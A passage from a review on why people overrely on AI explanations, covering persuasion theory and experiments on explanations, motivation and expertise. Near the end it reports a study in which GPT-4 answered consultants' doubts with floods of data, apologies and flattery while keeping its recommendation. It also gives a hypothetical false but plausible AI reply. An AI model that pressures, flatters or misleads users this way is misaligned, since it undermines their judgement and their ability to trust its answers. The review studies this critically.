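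Testing right answers with bad reasons would also help distinguish people who use flaws as a cue from people who think about the problem. The first group will reject an answer of 9% because the reasoning is poor, while the second may notice the poor reasoning and still conclude that 9% is correct. The headline experiment included invalid explanations for right labels, and these were not significantly less convincing than valid ones. This is slight evidence against the idea that people follow a general rule of distrusting bad logic, but the problems with the validity analysis apply here too.

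Kruglanski and Thompson recognize only one process, so for them the dispute is mostly about how much evidence the reader used. The dispute still matters in practice, because the shortcut works only as well as visible flaws predict wrong answers. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, nine of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained no contradiction, so a reader who relied on contradictions would have caught at most a quarter of the mistakes. Danry and colleagues point out that newer reasoning models still produce made-up claims, but with more sophisticated justifications. If these models' explanations also contain fewer contradictions, a reader who relies on visible flaws will have even fewer cues that an answer is wrong.

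## How motivation changes the route

People who care more about getting an answer right should read the AI's reasons more carefully. Dual-process models therefore predict that flaws in those reasons will count for more when people have a lot at stake, when the question affects them personally, when they expect to have to justify their decision to someone (psychologists call this accountability), or when they enjoy thinking. Petty and Cacioppo's model also predicts that cues will count for less, but in Chaiken's model cues can keep their influence. Raising the stakes may not reduce overreliance, because motivated readers can still miss a subtle flaw after a lot of thought, and neither model predicts that they will accept fewer wrong answers overall.

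In the invented experiment on the disease test, cue readers accepted the wrong answer 55% of the time on average, whatever its flaw. Argument readers accepted it 30% of the time when the flaw was blatant and 80% when it was subtle. Suppose higher stakes turn every cue reader into an argument reader. If half of the AI's wrong answers contain a subtle flaw, overreliance stays at 55%. If three quarters do, it rises to 67.5%. A researcher who recorded only overreliance would conclude that motivation makes no difference in the first case and does harm in the second, and would miss that everyone had started to weigh the reasons in both.

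### When checking is worth the effort

By the early 2020s, many experiments had found that explanations did not reduce overreliance, and some researchers blamed biases built into human thinking. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Helena Vasconcelos and her colleagues argued that people choose, often unconsciously, between relying on the AI, which takes no effort, and engaging with the task by solving it themselves or checking the AI's work. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task, so the explanation gave people no new reason to check.

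The paper states this cost-benefit account in words, but a simple version of it fits in one line. Checking is worthwhile if

p × d × V > c

where p is the chance that the AI is wrong, d is the chance that checking would then lead the reader to the right answer, V is the value of a right answer, and c is the cost of checking in time and effort.

To test the account, the researchers had online workers solve mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people had managed alone in pilot studies. The mazes were easy (10 squares by 10), medium (25 by 25) or hard (50 by 50). Some people saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the AI's path, either as a highlighted line on the maze or as written directions such as "left, up, right". When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it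 would find the mistake.

The table gives the estimated reduction in overreliance from each change. The last column assumes that the estimates are log odds, as their size implies.

| Change | Mazes | Reduction (95% interval) | Odds of accepting a wrong exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Highlighted path instead of no explanation** | Easy | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) | No clear change |
| **Highlighted path instead of no explanation** | Medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) | No clear change |
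| **Highlighted path instead of no explanation** | Hard | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) | Divided by about 5.7 |
| **Highlighted path instead of written directions** | Medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) | Divided by about 5.1 |
| **Highlighted path instead of written directions** | Hard | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) | Divided by about 5.1 |
| **Bonus of 50 cents per right answer instead of 1 cent** | Hard | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) | Divided by about 2.5 |

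The highlighted path helped where it saved the most work. It also made people more accurate in the hard mazes, so they weren't just rejecting more of the AI's suggestions. People who got the same information as written directions overrelied on the AI about as much as people who got no explanation.

The bonus is the most direct test of motivation. In this experiment the AI was wrong about a quarter of the mazes, and a careful check would always reveal the error, so checking was worth about 0.25 cents per maze with the small bonus and 12.5 cents with the large one. All 114 people solved half of their mazes under each bonus, and they accepted fewer wrong exits when the bonus was large. This shows that motivated people catch more mistakes when the mistakes can be caught, but they may not have given the AI's reasons more weight, because they could have earned the money by solving the maze themselves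 without looking at the AI's path. The experiment also couldn't test whether cues lost their influence, because it used only one AI and one description of it.

The most successful explanation may have worked as a cue. In one version, the highlighted path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. They had practised with feedback beforehand, so they could have learned that blue meant a wrong answer and stopped following the path.

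In a final experiment, the researchers measured how much of their pay 76 people would give up for the AI's explanation. On medium mazes, people gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 (roughly two cents) for a highlighted path than for written directions. This is good evidence that people value help that saves effort, but weaker evidence that they planned to use it to check the answer, because a clear path might also just make the answer feel safer.

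### Cost, confidence and flaws that checking misses

The cost-benefit account overlaps with Chaiken's sufficiency threshold, the degree of confidence at which a reader stops thinking. In both theories, trust in the AI discourages checking and higher stakes encourage it, either by raising the value of a right answer (cost-benefit) or by raising the confidence readers want (Chaiken). The theories differ when only the effort of checking changes. On the cost-benefit account, a fairly confident reader may still check if it takes one glance, and a very unsure reader may give up if it would take an hour. In Chaiken's theory, readers keep going until they are confident enough, provided they are able to.

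The failure of the written directions seems to favour the cost-benefit account, but Chaiken could reply that most people weren't able to follow them through a large maze. To tell the theories apart, researchers would need to measure people's confidence just before they decide whether to check, then see whether those who were already confident enough check more often when checking is easier.

Motivation helps unusually well with mazes, because d is close to 1 for anyone who makes the effort. In the disease test, d is close to 0 for Priya, and she doesn't know that. A bonus would probably make her reread the three steps, find them convincing again and become more confident that the answer is 90%. Someone who knew they couldn't spot such errors would have good reason not to read the steps, however much they cared about the answer.

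Most written rationales are also closer to the written directions than to the highlighted path in how much work they take to check. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos observes that developers have few explanations that take much less work to check than doing the task, and suggests that they build some.

High stakes don't guarantee that people will check an AI's answer when time is short. The maze paper cites a study in which clinicians had no time to go through explanations for individual patients and asked for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. They cared a great deal about being right and still preferred information about the source. In Liao and Sundar's terms, they were asking for a founded heuristic, which was reasonable given how little time they had.

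### Making people think before they see the advice

A designer can make it harder to accept the AI's answer without thinking, instead of making the answer easier to check. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested features that they call cognitive forcing functions. These interrupt quick acceptance, for instance by making people wait for the AI's advice, ask for it, or decide for themselves before seeing it.

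People overrelied on the AI significantly less with these features than with ordinary explanations. But according to the maze paper, they also followed correct advice less often, so part of the effect was a general reluctance to follow the AI. In Gajos's later experiments with Mamykina, answering first didn't help people learn from an AI's explanations, which supports this reading.

People high in *need for cognition*, the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking, benefited more from forcing than others did. This may be because forcing gives people an opportunity to think but doesn't make them want to, so someone who dislikes thinking can sit through a compulsory wait without using it to think.

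People also performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which gives companies little commercial reason to adopt them.

Later work has been less encouraging. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, cite recent experiments as evidence that such interventions may not be enough to reduce overreliance among people high in need for cognition, who were expected to benefit most. In one of their own earlier experiments, people could request explanations. Those high in need for cognition reported more confidence in their decisions but overrelied just as much as everyone else.

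### Do people who enjoy thinking resist wrong answers?

Researchers measure need for cognition by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems." A high score may not protect people against bad explanations. Cognitive reflection also seemed likely to protect them, but it did not do so reliably in Danry and colleagues' main experiment.

Cau and Spano looked for such a defence by reanalysing two experiments in which 242 people approved loans or screened job candidates with an AI's help. For each prediction, the AI showed its confidence and an explanation. Some people saw a *local* explanation, which showed how much each feature of the case, such as credit history, contributed to the prediction. Others saw a *model-centric* explanation, which summarized the AI's logic as rules or general indicators. Neither kind is a rationale, because both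 describe the AI's calculation.

Need for cognition did not significantly reduce overreliance by itself, but it did change the effect of the explanation when the AI was wrong and not very confident. In those cases, people low in need for cognition copied the AI's mistake less often with local explanations (about 11%) than with model-centric ones (28%), while people high in it copied the mistake more often with local explanations (24% against 17%). Cau and Spano suggest that analytical people engage more deeply with the details and persuade themselves that the AI's prediction is right. Tomas did something similar when he assumed that the 90% already accounted for the 1%.

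If this result held up, it would be a serious problem for the idea that thinking protects people. But the interaction was barely significant (p = .041) and is based on 133 decisions. The 146 people in the loan experiment were each meant to see two wrong, low-confidence predictions, which would make 292 decisions even without the hiring experiment, so the analysis seems to have left out more than half. The paper is also inconsistent about how it scored need for cognition, describing a median split in one place and a standardized score in another. And the published coefficients imply that people in the hiring task copied these mistakes between 62% and 81% of the time, far above the percentages in the text. The reversal is worth testing again, but it is too early to design an interface around it.

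In a more recent experiment, reported in *GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), 204 people each worked on 15 puzzles. For each puzzle, they gave an answer, read a rationale from GPT-5.4, and then gave a final answer. The rationale supported a wrong answer in five of the 15 puzzles. One group read the rationales as ordinary text. Another saw the same reasons as an argument graph, a diagram with lines connecting each conclusion to the statements for and against it. About half of each group had verbal puzzles, such as using a list of someone's movements to work out when they could have gone to the park. The rest completed visual patterns.

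In the verbal puzzles, people who saw graphs accepted wrong rationales 14.4 percentage points less often than people who read text. The gap was 19.9 points on hard puzzles, but graphs had no clear benefit on easy ones. In the visual puzzles, people who saw graphs rejected right answers 18.6 points more often and corrected wrong ones 23.3 points less often.

The clearest change in the visual puzzles was that people rejected too many right answers. Wang and colleagues' more convincing explanation is that a diagram of logical steps can match the structure of a verbal puzzle, whereas someone checking a visual pattern needs to look at the pattern. They also suggest that the graphs gave people a false sense of understanding in the visual puzzles, where people spent less time per puzzle (28 seconds against 37) but found the graphs more helpful. That doesn't fit very well, because a false sense of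 understanding should lead people to accept too many answers.

In an exploratory analysis, the benefit of graphs in the verbal puzzles also seems to have depended on need for cognition. Among people with high scores, graphs reduced agreement with wrong rationales by 19.5 points, while people with low scores did about as well with text as with graphs. Across both kinds of puzzle, graphs reduced overreliance more in people with higher scores (p = .009), but also led to a bigger increase in how often those people rejected right answers (p = .032). Discernment therefore improved by less than the fall in overreliance suggests.

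Wang and colleagues connect this result to the elaboration likelihood model. A graph makes an argument easier to evaluate, but it helps only people who are willing to evaluate it. This explanation is plausible, although people spent no longer on the verbal puzzles with graphs than with text, so if they thought more, they also thought faster.

The maze experiments suggest the opposite. Vasconcelos and her colleagues expected the highlighted path to make little difference to people high in need for cognition, because they would check the AI's answer anyway. The hard mazes did not show this pattern, but in an exploratory analysis of the medium mazes, the path helped people low in need for cognition most.

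One possible explanation for these differing results is that some aids help even readers who make little effort, while others help only those who are willing to think. A line through a wall is obvious even to someone who would never have solved the maze, so it helps unmotivated readers. An argument graph or a compulsory pause helps only readers who make use of it. This explanation is neat, but the findings behind it are scattered and mostly exploratory. A fair test would compare both kinds of aid in the same experiment.

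### Does the original effect replicate?

These analyses all build on a finding Cacioppo, Petty and Morris reported in 1983, that the difference between strong and weak arguments matters more to people high in need for cognition. If that finding is unreliable, the AI results have much less theoretical support.

*Many Labs 3* (2016), a project led by Charles Ebersole, tested ten known effects in 20 participant pools and an online sample. One was that argument strength matters more to people who enjoy thinking. FORRT's replication database entry, *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, records the outcome for this effect as mixed. Among 2,365 laboratory participants, strong arguments were clearly more compelling than weak ones, but the difference wasn't reliably larger for those who enjoy thinking.

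Petty and Cacioppo responded by pointing to possible limitations in how the project had run the experiment. Luttrell, Petty and Xu then compared the project's procedure with a revised one, and only the revised one produced the original interaction.

In *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017) repeated Luttrell's comparison in nine places with 1,219 people. The revised procedure again produced the interaction (p < .001), though it was much smaller than before. They could not confirm that the revised procedure worked better than the project's (p = .135). Luttrell's estimates of both effects fell outside the new 95% confidence intervals.

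The effect therefore probably exists but is small, explaining roughly 2% of the differences in people's attitudes. The procedure may well have mattered too, because a project with 2,365 people should almost certainly have detected an interaction of that size. The comparison between the two procedures was inconclusive, so it doesn't prove that they are equivalent.

For AI research, the effect's small size is a bigger problem than doubt about whether it exists. If each person makes one judgement, an experiment needs about 315 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction this small. The hard-maze experiment had 170 people in the relevant comparison, and the verbal-puzzle experiment had 107. Having each person make several judgements helps, but doesn't add people with different levels of need for cognition. Vasconcelos's null result is therefore weak evidence that the trait makes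 no difference. The positive results probably overstate the effect, because a small experiment can usually detect a small effect only when chance has exaggerated it.

Need for cognition is also an existing trait, so people with high scores may differ in other ways, such as education or practice with puzzles. The exam and razor experiments avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to conditions where the topic did or didn't affect them. Their results don't depend on how this dispute is resolved.

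### Wanting the right answer and wanting a particular answer

So far, motivation has meant wanting to be right. People who want to defend a view they already hold may think just as hard, but mostly about the flaws in arguments against it.

Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017) summarizes a well-known experiment by Kahan and colleagues in which a large, representative sample of Americans evaluated a maths problem. People got it wrong when it conflicted with their prior beliefs, and this happened mainly among those who were good with numbers. Ballarini and Sloman later reported that they had failed to replicate the effect, and *Key Insight* also examines whether their experiment was a convincing replication. If the effect is real, people can use skill and effort to support whichever conclusion they prefer.

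In the disease test, a woman who has just tested positive and badly wants to be healthy has a strong motive to challenge the AI's answer of 90%. Like Tomas, she may keep asking what happened to the 1%. A campaigner for mass screening who has told audiences for years that a positive result means you are ill may read the three steps just as closely and agree with each one. If the AI gave the right answer of 9%, the patient would accept it with relief, and the campaigner would look for a mistake. The desire to defend a view can therefore reduce or increase overreliance, depending on whether the AI's mistake supports that view.

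In the AI experiments in this section, participants were motivated almost entirely to be right. Vasconcelos and colleagues paid them up to 50 cents per maze, and they had no personal stake in which exit was correct. Participants in the loan and hiring experiments earned 12 pence per correct decision about strangers. Wang and colleagues offered up to $4 for accuracy on logic puzzles. These results may apply to someone checking a spreadsheet formula with an AI, but they are poor evidence about someone asking whether a vaccine is safe or whether their own side's economic policy works.

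Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice may make them a little more defensive, because they then have their own answer to protect. This could explain some of the cases where people rejected correct advice under cognitive forcing, but it can't explain why graphs did worse than text in the visual puzzles, since everyone in that experiment answered first.

Accountability could make people more or less likely to accept a wrong AI answer, but none of these experiments tested it. An employee who has to explain a decision to a neutral auditor has a reason to look for flaws in the AI's answer. If the employee has to explain it to the manager who bought the AI, agreeing with the AI is easier to defend than overruling it, even when the employee has doubts. Chaiken would call this a motive to make a good impression.

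To see which motive is at work, researchers could ask people for their views on a topic and then show them wrong AI answers with detectable flaws. Half of the answers would support those views and half would oppose them. A bonus for accuracy should make people reject more of both kinds. If they reject more of the opposing answers but still accept the supporting ones, the bonus has made them work harder to defend the views they already held.

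## How expertise changes the route

A person who wants to find a flaw in an AI's answer must also be able to recognize it. Many plans for using AI safely end with an expert checking the answer, because experts are supposed to have this ability. But "expertise" can mean knowledge of the subject, knowledge of AI, skill in reasoning, or just the belief that one knows a lot. Researchers often measure the belief because they can do so with a single question instead of a full test of knowledge.

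A person can have one kind of knowledge and lack another. The German doctors who told Gigerenzer and Hoffrage that the chance of disease was 90% knew far more medicine than most patients, but they lacked the one piece of statistics the problem depends on.

### What each kind of expertise should do

The two dual-process models imply a different prediction for each kind.

| | What should change | Wrong answers the reader should catch | Wrong answers the reader should miss |
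|---|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge of the subject** | Flaws become visible | Those that conflict with something the reader knows | Those that fit the cases the reader usually sees |
| **Knowledge of AI** | Fluency and confidence count for less | Those on topics where the reader knows the AI is weak | Those on topics where the AI seems reliable |
| **Skill in reasoning** | Gaps between reasons and conclusion become visible | Those that rest on an invalid step | Those that follow validly from a false premise |
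| **Belief in one's own knowledge** | The reader's first answer counts for more | Those that contradict a first answer that was right | Those that repeat the reader's own mistake |

Subject knowledge can backfire in two ways. First, the reader may repair a bad argument without noticing. A specialist at a clinic where about half of the referred patients have the disease might read the AI's three steps in the disease test and supply the missing premise from her own experience. For her patients, the answer would be about 91%. Although she knows much more than Priya, she may be even more convinced by the AI's answer of 90%.

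Experts may also stop reading early. In Chaiken's model, readers stop once they are confident enough, and someone who already knows the answer may be that confident before reading the first step of the AI's reasoning. A doctor who remembers that most positive results in screening are false would immediately reject an AI's claim that a positive result means a 90% chance of disease, and would be right. If the doctor applied the same memory to a specialist's patients, among whom the disease is more common, he would reject a correct answer just as quickly.

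Knowing about AI mostly means knowing about the source of an answer. Leo was impressed by numbered steps, but someone who knows that a language model can attach them to any answer shouldn't be. Knowing that AI makes mistakes, however, isn't enough to identify which answers are wrong. If a course on AI makes a reader equally wary of right and wrong answers, her overreliance falls but her discernment stays the same. To improve her discernment, she would have to learn where the AI tends to fail.

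People's belief in their own knowledge should make them more likely to reject advice that differs from their own answer, but it doesn't make flaws in the advice easier to see. Rejecting the advice helps only those whose own answer was right.

### What persuasion research found about prior knowledge

In the elaboration likelihood model, people need both motivation and ability to think carefully about a message, and knowledge is part of that ability. Raising the stakes increases motivation, so it should widen the gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments most among people who know the subject.

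*The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a Purdue University dissertation supervised by Alice Eagly, found the opposite in two experiments that varied how much the outcome mattered to people. In both, as in the comprehensive exam experiment, strong arguments had a larger advantage over weak ones when the outcome mattered. But in the first experiment this happened only among people who considered themselves poorly informed about the topic. People who call themselves well informed may just be confident, but the second experiment varied knowledgeability directly and got the same result.

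Higher stakes may change nothing for knowledgeable people because they already read critically when little is at stake, since spotting a weak argument takes them almost no effort. Or they may have already made up their minds and pay little attention to the arguments in either case. If strong arguments beat weak ones by two points at both levels of stakes, the first explanation is right, but if the gap is close to zero at both, the second is. The dissertation leans towards the second, concluding that involvement based on personal stakes may not affect firmly established attitudes.

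If expert readers spot weak arguments without trying, they are protected from wrong AI answers even when they are bored or in a hurry. On the other explanation, they have stopped listening, so they are protected only as long as they are right, and an AI with good reasons won't be able to correct them when they are wrong.

In Stiff's pooled experiments, knowledge made no difference to the effect of evidence. Persuasion research therefore offers no simple rule that people who know more weigh arguments better.

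### Physicians and chemists

Gaube and colleagues tested the effect of medical expertise in *Do as AI say* (2021). Physicians looked at chest X-rays and read diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice lower when it was labelled as AI, but physicians with less experience of the task did not. Wrong advice made diagnoses less accurate regardless of its label.

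The radiologists evidently had an opinion about AI along with their expertise. That opinion was a reaction to the source of the advice, and it doesn't replace noticing what is wrong with the advice itself. The study is a better test than most because it varied the label and the correctness of the advice separately. It still can't show whether physicians who followed wrong advice found it convincing or adopted it without much thought.

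Experts may discount advice from algorithms in general. He and colleagues cite research by Logg and colleagues in which experts discounted it more than laypeople did. Like the wary reader from the AI course, someone who discounts all such advice will accept fewer wrong answers without having better judgement.

In January 2026, *The Impact of AI Generated Content on Decision Making* examined subject knowledge more closely, though with only 30 students. About half studied chemical or environmental engineering. Everyone gave an opinion on eight topics, four involving chemistry (such as a chemical leak in Ohio) and four unrelated to it (such as banning TikTok). They then read five texts on each topic, written by AI or humans, and could change their opinions. The researchers then told them the source of each text, and they could change their opinions again. On half the topics, the researchers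 swapped the labels, presenting AI texts as human and vice versa.

Students were less likely to change their minds on topics they knew better. Each extra point on a five-point scale of familiarity was associated with about 39% lower odds of changing their minds, but the students rated their own familiarity. The paper concludes that people were less likely to change their minds on topics that need specialist knowledge, yet whether a topic was in chemistry isn't among the significant predictors in its regression. Compared with other postgraduates, undergraduates had about six times the odds of changing their minds, and PhD students about ten times. There is no obvious reason why expertise would work like that, and with 30 people the result may well be noise.

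The interviews are more informative. Doctoral students in chemistry tended to explain their reasoning at length and to focus on the chemistry in a text more than on its author's conclusion, which sounds like the central route. Undergraduates in the same field could stop early, satisfied with having heard something in a lecture, but a half-remembered lecture is risky to check an AI against. Students without a chemistry background either spent longer on the texts or decided without fully understanding them.

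None of the students, including the chemists, noticed that any text was by an AI. Even on topics in their own field, the chemists assumed that the stated sources were accurate.

Several of the doctoral students claimed that their training made them less likely to be misled. The study couldn't test this, because the researchers had fact-checked every text and there were no errors to catch. A student who kept her opinion might have been right to, or might have ignored good evidence. The researchers could test the claim by planting an error in some of the chemistry texts and seeing whether the doctoral students rejected those and still accepted the accurate ones.

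### Knowing how AI works

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) compared how people with and without a background in AI understood the same explanations. Participants watched three robots cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. The robots made identical moves and differed only in how they "thought out loud". One gave reasons in ordinary language, another only stated what it was doing, and the third displayed numbers.

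The numbers were Q-values, a program's learned estimates of how useful each available action is in its current situation. The program picks the action with the highest number. These values accurately show how it chooses, but they don't explain why jumping left is a good idea. A person would have to know what the program had learned, and from what, to get much more out of them.

Both groups trusted the numbers more than they had reason to. For people without an AI background, the numbers may have worked purely as a cue. Lahaye's lecture slides, *Explainable AI* (2024), quote one of them on NR, the robot with the numbers: "Because I could not understand [NR's] output, I deemed it to be intelligent." This person couldn't have been weighing the content.

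Participants with AI training were more inclined to overtrust the numbers than those without it. One trained participant admitted not understanding the robot's method, but could see that it was calculating something and preferred that to a robot that showed no method. Others thought they could do more with numbers if something went wrong. According to VentureBeat's *Even experts are too quick to rely on AI explanations, study finds* (2021), the researchers concluded that this group saw diagnostic value in the numbers "even when their meaning was unclear".

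Expertise can plausibly mislead people who work with AI. They have learned that finding a fault often requires numbers. That rule is well founded in their work, but they may also apply it to numbers they can't interpret. In Chaiken's terms, training has given them an extra heuristic.

The experiment measured impressions such as how intelligent or understandable each robot seemed. The robots all took the same successful route, so nobody had the chance to accept a wrong decision. The experiment therefore doesn't show that AI experts overrely more, though it does count against assuming that they are immune to cues.

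More specific knowledge about AI has done better at reducing overreliance. He and colleagues describe two experiments by Chiang and colleagues. In the first, a short lesson on how an AI model can perform differently on unfamiliar data reduced overreliance on the model for such data. In the second, a lesson in machine learning reduced overreliance only among people who were already good at the task. These results fit the prediction that knowing where an AI fails is more useful than knowing that it can fail, and they suggest that a warning works best on people who can reach a better answer than the AI's on their own.

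Ehsan and colleagues also recount Passi and Jackson's finding that business analysts saw an AI's accuracy score as a measure of how good the system was overall, while data scientists thought about the kinds of error behind it, such as false positives. The data scientists' habit would help a lot in the disease test, because someone who hears that a test is right 91% of the time and immediately asks how many of the positives are false has nearly solved the problem.

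### Thinking you know

He and colleagues tested whether people who overestimate their own competence rely too little on AI. Their 249 participants answered two sets of six logic questions, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right on four of the six. After each set, they estimated how many they had got right. The table shows the results for the first set.

| | Underestimated their score | Estimated it accurately | Overestimated it |
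|---|---|---|---|
| **Final answers that were right** | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| **Final answers that matched the AI's** | 70% | 69% | 59% |
| **Switched to the AI's right answer after a wrong first answer** | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| **Kept a right first answer when the AI was wrong** | 67% | 41% | 27% |

As predicted, people who overestimated themselves followed the AI less. Simple stubbornness should also have made them good at resisting wrong advice, but when the advice was wrong, they kept their right answers less often than people who underestimated themselves, and no more often than people who judged their score accurately. So overconfidence went with rejecting good advice but did not protect against bad advice.

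The last row warrants some caution because the AI was wrong on only two questions in each set. Each person's score in that row is based on at most two questions, and on none for someone who answered both wrong without the AI.

The whole table has a bigger problem. People estimated their scores *after* seeing the advice, so how much they relied on the AI helped determine which column they ended up in. Suppose two people each get two questions right alone and guess at the end that they got three. One accepts the AI's correct advice on two more questions and finishes with four, so she counts as underestimating herself. The other rejects that advice and finishes with two, so he counts as overestimating himself, even though they were equally sure of themselves. Overconfidence may well make people reject advice, but this experiment would have produced some of the same pattern even if it didn't.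 Asking people to rate themselves before they saw any advice would have avoided this.

He and colleagues also gave some people a four-question tutorial that showed them their mistakes. The average error in people's estimates of their own scores fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. People who had overestimated themselves then went from 46% right to 51%, while those who had underestimated themselves fell from 73% to 55%. The researchers suggest that the tutorial gave the second group an inflated view of their own ability, or put them off the AI by exposing one of its errors. They may be right, but they had sorted people by how they did on six questions, and people who do unusually well on six questions will usually do worse on the next six. When they compared everyone who had the tutorial with everyone who hadn't, they found no reliable effect on accuracy or reliance.

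Rushing doesn't seem to explain the overconfidence. The lowest-scoring quarter of participants, most of whom overestimated themselves, took slightly longer than the top quarter (about 34 minutes versus 30). It is unknown whether they spent the time on the AI's advice, on the question or on defending their first answer. The highlighted phrases that served as explanations had no measurable effect in any group.

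People's reported trust in an AI can also differ from how much they rely on it. In an experiment by Schaffer and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, people who considered themselves very familiar with a game reported more trust in a computer assistant but relied on it less. They may have trusted the assistant but trusted their own judgement more. Feeling knowledgeable may also protect people less against wrong answers when an AI gives reasons, as in Danry and colleagues' experiment with news headlines.

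### Consultants who questioned the answer

So far each reader has received one explanation and made a decision. With a chatbot, an expert who doubts an answer can say so. A study called *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by Kate Kellogg, Steven Randazzo, Hila Lifshitz and colleagues, examined what happens next. Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, describes how 72 employees of the Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. (Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244. The 72 may be those among them who tried to check GPT-4's work.)

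The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics in GPT-4's replies. When consultants questioned a recommendation, the replies escalated in three stages:

1. GPT-4 added statistics and other information in support of its original conclusion.
2. If the consultant pressed further, it apologised, flattered and promised to be transparent, but kept the conclusion.
3. If the questions continued, it drew on more kinds of appeal at once, presenting itself as credible, restating its logic and building rapport.

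The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". GPT-4 would tell a consultant "You are correct in your assessment" and go on recommending the same thing.

The log records only what GPT-4 wrote, so it can't establish whether the consultants weighed further arguments or gave in to pressure. Poungpeth and colleagues' audit of chatbot replies can't establish the route either. Judged by content alone, an apology or talk of what "we" should do would count as a cue, because neither is a reason to invest in a clothing brand. A sales comparison is a reason, so it would count as an argument. But a consultant might check the comparison against the company's accounts, or might see a screen full of figures and assume the work was thorough.

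The flood of data is the hardest part to classify. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes large volumes of unrequested analysis that could overwhelm consultants and lead them to override their own judgement. A message consisting entirely of arguments could still persuade by the peripheral route in that case, because an overwhelmed consultant can't weigh them. Randazzo leaves both possibilities open when he describes users as persuaded "or just simply beaten down enough" to accept the output.

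A consultant who is worn down may not have been persuaded, and may submit GPT-4's recommendation just to be finished while privately thinking it is wrong. Asking the consultants a week later, without the chatbot, which brand they would choose could help distinguish persuasion from giving in. To separate the effect of arguments from that of cues, the researchers could replace some of the follow-up replies with filler of the same length and tone.

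The published accounts don't report how many consultants gave in, so even the size of the effect on people is uncertain. No one randomly assigned consultants to push harder, so those who pushed hardest may have done so because the replies were already bad. Downes, a critic of the study, doubts that the business case has a correct answer. If it doesn't, a consultant who followed GPT-4 wasn't necessarily overrelying on it, and GPT-4 wasn't necessarily wrong to defend its choice. He also points out that GPT-4 dates from 2023. The study doesn't show whether later models concede more readily or argue better.

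The study does support the point that it matters where experts check. When someone asks an AI to justify its answer, the AI's reply determines what evidence they see. Suppose Tomas had typed in his question about the missing 1%. He might have been thanked for a good question and told that the 1% applies only before the test, and that a positive result replaces it. That is false, but it sounds like something a statistician would say. Tomas knew enough to ask but could not have judged the reply, so he would probably have ended up more confident than if he had never asked. Kim and colleagues saw much the same in their initial study when people questioned ChatGPT further.

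Counting out 1,000 patients on paper would have settled the question. Walsh likewise advises people to check facts outside the chat. An expert has the advantage of being able to check an answer against other sources, including her own memory, but she loses some of this advantage when she argues with the AI within the chat.

### Which kinds of expertise help

The best evidence for reducing overreliance is for narrow knowledge that matches the mistake, such as Chiang's lesson on where a model fails. An hour of training in base rates taught many of Feufel's medical students to solve problems like the disease test, so it should reduce overreliance there too, but the students in that experiment weren't shown an AI's wrong answer.

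Broad credentials are less reliable protection against wrong AI answers. Wrong advice misled physicians, including radiologists, and a background in AI made people more impressed by numbers they couldn't interpret. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, better-educated people were less susceptible to misleading explanations, but education combines subject knowledge, reasoning skill and confidence, so it's unclear which helped. Reasoning skill has had the least direct testing. Cognitive reflection did not reliably protect people in Danry and colleagues' experiment, and results are mixed for enjoyment of thinking, which is different from skill at it. The evidence is weakest for believing oneself an expert, which in He's experiment was associated with rejecting right answers but not with catching wrong ones.

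Almost none of these studies measured how the experts were reading. The interviews with chemistry students come closest, but those students never saw a false text. A radiologist who rejects a wrong diagnosis may have found the flaw in the advice, recognised the disease before reading it, or distrusted its stated source. Only the ability to find the flaw would protect her when the X-ray is difficult and she has come to trust the AI.
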